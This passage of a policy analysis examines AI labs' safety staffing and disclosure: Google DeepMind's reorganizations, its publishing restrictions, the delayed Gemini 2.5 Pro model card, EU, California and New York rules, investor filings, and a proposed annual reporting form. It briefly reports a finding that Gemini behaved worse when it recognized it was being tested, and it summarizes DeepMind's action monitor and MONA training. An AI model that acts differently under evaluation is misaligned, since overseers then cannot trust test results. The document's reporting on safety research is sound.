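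Treating the two labs as one isn't enough, however, because Google has since moved more teams between divisions. According to Pichai in *Building for our AI future*, it transferred the Responsible AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind in April 2024. It also transferred the remaining Google Research teams that built AI models, and had recently moved other responsibility teams to its central Trust and Safety group. Fairness papers by the same person could therefore count for Google Research in 2023 and for Google DeepMind in 2025.

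DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Google was preparing to move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. If the lab's only safety staff were those 90 people and 50 on the AGI safety team, the move would reduce a broad headcount from 140 to 50 but leave a count of AGI safety researchers unchanged. Google would still employ all 140.

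The move could still weaken their work. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that team members feared losing access to what the Gemini developers were doing, which they needed to ask the right research questions. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in the lab, and Google refused. The company denied that the change would affect its safety programs. A headcount series that follows the team members wherever Google moves them would avoid a false drop in staff, but it wouldn't detect a loss of access.

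Strauss and colleagues found that Google's public papers on generative AI fell steeply from 2023 to 2024. A change of boundary inside Google can't explain the drop, because they combined all of Google and DeepMind in every year. But their figure covers every topic, so it doesn't show that safety papers fell.

### New publishing rules

In April 2025, two years after the merger, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Work that could reveal commercially valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products had become harder to publish. DeepMind responded that it remained committed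 to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

The reply contains no denial of the embargo, but an embargo only delays papers. The part about product weaknesses is more worrying for safety research, since much of that research involves finding weaknesses, and a reviewer who dislikes bad news can stop a paper altogether.

The lab did publish some unflattering results about its own models. The safety team's list of work from the two years to July 2026 includes a finding that Gemini could behave worse when it recognized it was being tested. The reason was fairly innocent, since the model took the test as a measure of strategic skill. The list can't show what reviewers rejected.

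That same week, on April 2, Google DeepMind (2025) presented a long paper, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", which sets out the lab's plans to prevent severe harm from AI systems about as capable as people. One part of the plan is a monitor for an AI system's actions. The monitor should detect when it can't determine whether an action is safe, and then block the action or send it to someone for review.

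Another part is a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimization with nonmyopic approval. Ordinary training can reward a system for a multi-step trick even if nobody understands the early steps. MONA rewards each step without counting its later results. Instead, an overseer judges in advance whether the step looks like part of a good plan. The system can still make long plans, but only ones whose benefits the overseer can foresee, so it has no incentive to set up such a trick.

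A plan like this is useful to other researchers and reveals little about how to beat Gemini, so it is the kind of safety paper that the stricter rules would allow. Its publication is good evidence that the lab was still investing in long-term safety, but weak evidence that its researchers could publish freely. It also adds only one to a count of papers, the same as a four-page note would.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

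Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card reporting its safety tests. In July 2023, it had promised the White House to publish such reports for all major new models more powerful than the best then available. It made similar promises to the G7 countries that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A spokesperson said on April 2 that a report was "forthcoming", but it still hadn't appeared a week later (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

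The model card came out on April 16 and was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" and noted that it lacked key results, such as whether the model could be tricked into giving instructions for biological weapons. In Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), he suggested that Google might not have finished testing or might have decided to withhold results until the model was available to all its users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

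Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives some support to the second explanation. It says Google will publish one detailed report for each family of models, with the next due after the 2.5 series becomes generally available. At the time, Google was calling the model a preview but also offering it widely to American college students. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether a preview counts as a release.

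A longer report seems to have followed in late June. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). They wanted the company to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to name the model's outside testers. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute was among the testers. In April, it had not answered when Fortune asked whether the institute had tested the model.

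Seven months before the release, the safety team had written that it took pride in "setting the bar on transparency around evaluations", and it had published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.0 and 1.5. The lab later published a safety framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, so the lapse wasn't permanent. Google seems to have put the launch ahead of prompt disclosure in this case. Outsiders can't tell from a late report whether it also put the launch ahead of the testing. The episode doesn't affect the Future of Life Institute's yearly paper counts, which exclude model cards.

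### ChatGPT, reorganizations and science papers

The merger was a response to competition. Google had declared a "code red" after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as the company's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. If DeepMind's safety research changed in 2023, ChatGPT could have caused the change even without a merger. Hassabis also wrote in his note that Google's AI leaders had already been coordinating their work "over recent months", so the last months before April 2023 can't be treated as entirely pre-merger.

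An analyst could partly separate the effects of the merger from those of the code red by comparing two groups at Google. The Responsible AI teams went through the code red but stayed outside the merged lab until April 2024, while Brain's safety researchers joined it. If both groups' output changed in the same way during the merged lab's first year, the merger would be an unlikely cause. The groups would be small and studied different subjects, so only a large difference would be informative. The comparison would also have to exclude papers from the first months, since work on them had probably begun before the merger.

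Later changes at Google are harder to separate because the merger, the new safety organization and the arrival of the Responsible AI teams all happened within twelve months, so yearly figures for 2024 reflect all three. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting directly to Pichai. Engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence, while a Google spokesperson said it would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. If the engineers are right, the April 2023 merger was one step in an integration that was still going on three years later.

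The lab's large output of scientific papers affects only the safety share. The paper on AlphaFold2, the lab's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors. Of these, 13 have left, and the lab has reassigned many of the others, some to Gemini. But Zeki found that the lab was gaining specialists in machine learning for science. Suppose the lab publishes 250 papers, of which 150 are on science and 10 are on safety, a safety share of 4%. If the number of science papers falls by half, the share rises to 5.7% without any more safety research. Leaving out the science papers gives 10 out of 100 both before and after the fall, which is a better measure of how the lab divides its work on general AI.

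### Staff, papers and openness

The merger is most useful as evidence about staff numbers. The AGI safety team nearly doubled in the 20 months after the start of 2023, so it did not shrink when the merged lab took on Google's main AI product, at least at first. The team had been growing almost as fast before then, so it is hard to attribute the increase to the merger. No comparable figures are public for Google Brain's safety researchers or the Responsible AI teams, which may have fared differently.

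Published paper counts don't yet show whether safety research grew or shrank after the merger. Each count either changes which teams it covers in April 2023, covers all of Google, or begins only a few months before the merger. The missing data is mostly public, and one careful researcher could probably assemble it in a few weeks.

The clearest effect of commercial pressure has been on openness. The reported publishing rules protect products and techniques from competitors, which matters much more to a lab with a chatbot to sell. But the rules came two years after the merger, and companies that had not merged behaved similarly that spring. OpenAI published its safety report on a product called Deep Research weeks late and decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1, while critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too thin. The Trump administration had also signaled that it would regulate AI more lightly,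 which made it less risky to disclose less. Competition to sell AI models therefore explains the decline in openness better than the merger does, although the merger put DeepMind's researchers at the center of that competition.

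## What do the labs have to disclose?

As of early December 2026, the European Union, California and New York do not require labs to publish how much staff, money or compute they devote to safety. Their rules are mainly about how companies manage dangerous models, and the labs' financial filings don't list safety as a separate expense.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

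The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the only one of these rules that deals directly with safety resources. It requires a lab's management to make sure that the people responsible for systemic risk have appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. But it sets no minimum and doesn't require labs to report a number, so a lab with 20 people on this work and one with 200 could both call their resources appropriate.

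The lab sends its risk-management framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. The public gets summaries at most, and the lab can remove sensitive commercial information from them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also had the power to request information, which could include the staff and compute figures behind a lab's claim to have appropriate resources. The lab's answer would normally stay confidential.

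### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The framework has to describe the company's internal governance, but not how many people carry it out.

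California's *SB 53* (2025) comes close to defining a safety employee. Its whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company needs some idea of who these people are to follow the law, so it could presumably count them. The count would be narrow, though, and might leave out a researcher who studies the basic science of interpretability.

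Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers will have to file disclosures with the state, publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. These requirements don't include figures for safety staff, budgets or compute.

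New York could require more disclosure later. The act gives the state's Department of Financial Services "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use that authority to require staff figures, although companies could argue that a headcount goes beyond the act's purpose.

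Written descriptions of safety practices are a poor substitute for numbers. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

### What investors can see

American accounting rules require listed companies to report their total spending on research and development, but not to break it down by purpose. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 gives a total of $49.3 billion, which covers Google's products as well as Google DeepMind. If the lab had 150 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year, they would account for 0.3% of that total, so the team could double without visibly changing it.

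Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026 and raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent that amount in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. The expense line doesn't separate safety experiments from other computing. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from a close reading of the filing include no figure for safety spending. One could appear elsewhere in the filing's 421 pages, but safety is not among the main expenses.

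Anthropic estimated that safety took 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July. At that share throughout the first half of the year, safety would have used about $134 million of compute if research and development made up a quarter of the $8.945 billion, and about $402 million if it made up three quarters. A separate line in the accounts for research and development compute would remove most of that uncertainty.

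Safety's share of spending also depends on which total is used. Anthropic's operating costs for those six months were about $17.0 billion, based on the revenue and operating loss that EconoTimes lists. The filing also includes a $72.4 billion expense from revaluing financial instruments, which is not a cost of running the company. If Anthropic had spent $300 million on safety, that would be 1.8% of its operating costs but 0.3% of the two combined.

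OpenAI has no public prospectus yet, only a confidential draft from June 2026. The journalist Ed Zitron published its audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, the accounts show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. The payments to Microsoft don't show what OpenAI used the compute for. The older filings, from OpenAI's nonprofit and DeepMind's UK company, don't list safety spending separately either.

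A Delaware law may be more useful. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so they must give stockholders a statement at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit. The statement must include facts measured against standards chosen by the board. Since Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly, its board could reasonably choose safety staff or compute as a standard, but it could also choose the number of safety reports published.

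| Source | What it contains about safety resources | Who sees it | Public safety figure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | A commitment to appropriate staff, money and compute | AI Office, with summaries at most for the public | No |
| California's SB 53 | A description of internal governance | Public, with redactions | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mostly the same as in California | Public and state regulator | No |
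| Alphabet's annual report | One total for all research and development | Public | No |
| Anthropic's prospectus | One total for compute and infrastructure | Public | None among the main expenses |
| OpenAI's draft prospectus | Not known | Market regulator | No |
| Delaware benefit statement | Facts chosen by the board | Stockholders | Only if the board chooses one |

### How a required figure could mislead

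If a law required labs to report a safety figure, they would have a reason to make it look large. There is good evidence that companies relabel expenses when the label is worth money. China used to give large tax cuts to companies whose research spending exceeded a set share of their sales. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimated that about a quarter of the research spending these companies reported was other expenses relabeled as research. A reporting rule with no tax cut would give labs a weaker incentive, but journalists and regulators would still compare the figures.

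Labs could relabel staff without lying. For example, a lab might report 60 safety FTEs one year and 110 the next, an increase of 83%, where the second figure includes 45 computer security engineers previously counted as infrastructure staff. The new label is defensible because protecting a model from theft prevents harm. But under the old definition, the lab's safety staff grew from 60 to 65, or 8%. If the lab had 44 such engineers in the first year, its safety staff grew from 104 to 110 under the new definition, or 6%.

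Compute is even easier to reassign because safety and product teams use the same models. Suppose a lab uses 900 units of compute to train a model, then 60 to improve it for customers and 40 to test its safety. If only the tests count, safety gets 4% of the compute. But the tests needed the model, so the lab might also assign part of the training to safety. If it divides the 900 units in the same 60:40 ratio as the later work, safety's share rises to 40%, even though the lab has done the same work.

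The lab would probably have trained the model anyway, so the 4% is a much better measure of its safety effort. A reporting rule should count only compute that the lab used because of the safety work, and list shared training separately. Some training runs would still be hard to classify, such as one that makes a chatbot both more helpful and less likely to assist with a crime.

### Definitions, past years and audits

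The simplest protection is a fixed definition with examples of what to include and exclude. When the definition has to change, the lab should recalculate its figures for several past years. In the example of the security engineers, readers would then compare 110 with 104 instead of 60. The lab should also publish figures under both definitions for at least one year, so readers can see how much of the change comes from the new wording.

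An outside auditor would also have to check the count, because the lab would apply the definition to its own staff. The auditor could draw a random sample of the employees whom the lab counts as safety staff and check their assignments, managers and some of their work. Suppose the lab claims 400 full-time safety researchers, and 80 of the 100 in the sample meet the definition. The best estimate is then 320, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 290 to 350. This audit would easily expose large-scale relabelling, but it couldn't confirm that a team had grown by 5%.

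The auditor should also check employees the lab didn't count as safety staff. A lab that wanted its safety team to appear to grow could undercount it in the first year and then gradually add people who had been doing safety work all along.

### Reasons to withhold the figures

The labs have legitimate reasons to be cautious about publishing detailed figures, which could help competitors hire away their staff and reveal when the next model will be ready. Spies and criminals could also use a list of small, important teams to choose targets.

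These concerns apply much less to yearly totals than to names or project details. A lab could also publish its compute figures a year late, or give the absolute amounts to an auditor and publish only the shares. Anthropic now has less reason to hide its total compute, since its spending on compute is public.

A regulator might instead publish only a combined figure for all companies, but the industry has too few companies for this to hide much. The EU's safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. If three labs reported a combined 500 safety staff, a lab with 150 would know that its two rivals had 350 between them. The public would also be unable to compare labs.

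The most serious difficulty is that many jobs combine safety and product work. An engineer might spend Monday on a filter for dangerous requests and the rest of the week making the chatbot faster. The lab may have no record of how she divides her time, and its lawyers may not want to publish an estimate that an investor could later call misleading. These are good reasons to round the figures and explain how the lab estimated them, but not to publish nothing. Companies already make much harder estimates in their accounts, including the value of the financial instruments behind Anthropic's $72.4 billion expense.

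### A short reporting form

The form below would cover most of what outsiders need. Each lab would fill it in once a year.

| Item | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Safety FTEs, long-term research | Time spent on alignment, interpretability and control that is not meant for a current product |
| Safety FTEs, testing | Time spent testing models for dangerous abilities or unintended behavior |
| Safety FTEs, product safeguards | Time spent on filters, misuse monitoring and training current models to behave safely |
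| Total technical FTEs | All research and engineering time on AI models and products, including the three items above but not engineers who work for the sales side |
| Compute used by each | Computing work, adjusted for chip speed, that the lab ran only for that type of safety work, plus the total for research and development, with shared training listed separately |
| Projects finished | Pieces of research with a named leader that took at least one month of full-time work and that the lab completed or stopped that year, divided into safety and other |
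| Projects published | Finished projects whose main results the lab made public within 12 months, in a paper, post or system card, divided in the same way |

The staff items would include fellows and other temporary researchers, and people with mixed jobs would be counted by the share of their time spent on safety. Computer security, policy and communications staff would not count as safety staff, but a lab could report them in a note. Stopped projects would count as finished, because otherwise a lab could avoid reporting an unwelcome result by ending the project early.

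An invented lab's answers for two years, one before it had a product and one several years later, show how the items work together.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety FTEs, long-term research | 20 | 30 |
| Safety FTEs, testing | 5 | 30 |
| Safety FTEs, product safeguards | 5 | 60 |
| Total technical FTEs | 200 | 1,500 |
| Safety's share of technical FTEs | 15% | 8% |
| Safety's share of research and development compute | 8% | 2% |
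| Safety projects finished | 25 | 80 |
| Safety projects published | 20 | 32 |

The lab has four times as many safety staff as before, but half of them now work on product safeguards. The number of staff doing long-term research grew by half, while their share of all technical staff fell from 10% to 2%. The number of finished safety projects more than tripled, but a count of publications would show growth of 60%, because the lab now publishes 40% of its finished safety projects, down from 80%.

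The first form would have to include figures from before the labs had products to be useful for studying commercialization. That means starting in 2018 or earlier for OpenAI and 2022 or earlier for DeepMind. Payroll records from those years probably still exist, so the labs could reconstruct the staff figures fairly well, with former managers helping to identify who did what. Logs of computing jobs may be gone, and a lab that no longer has them should leave the computing figures for those years blank.
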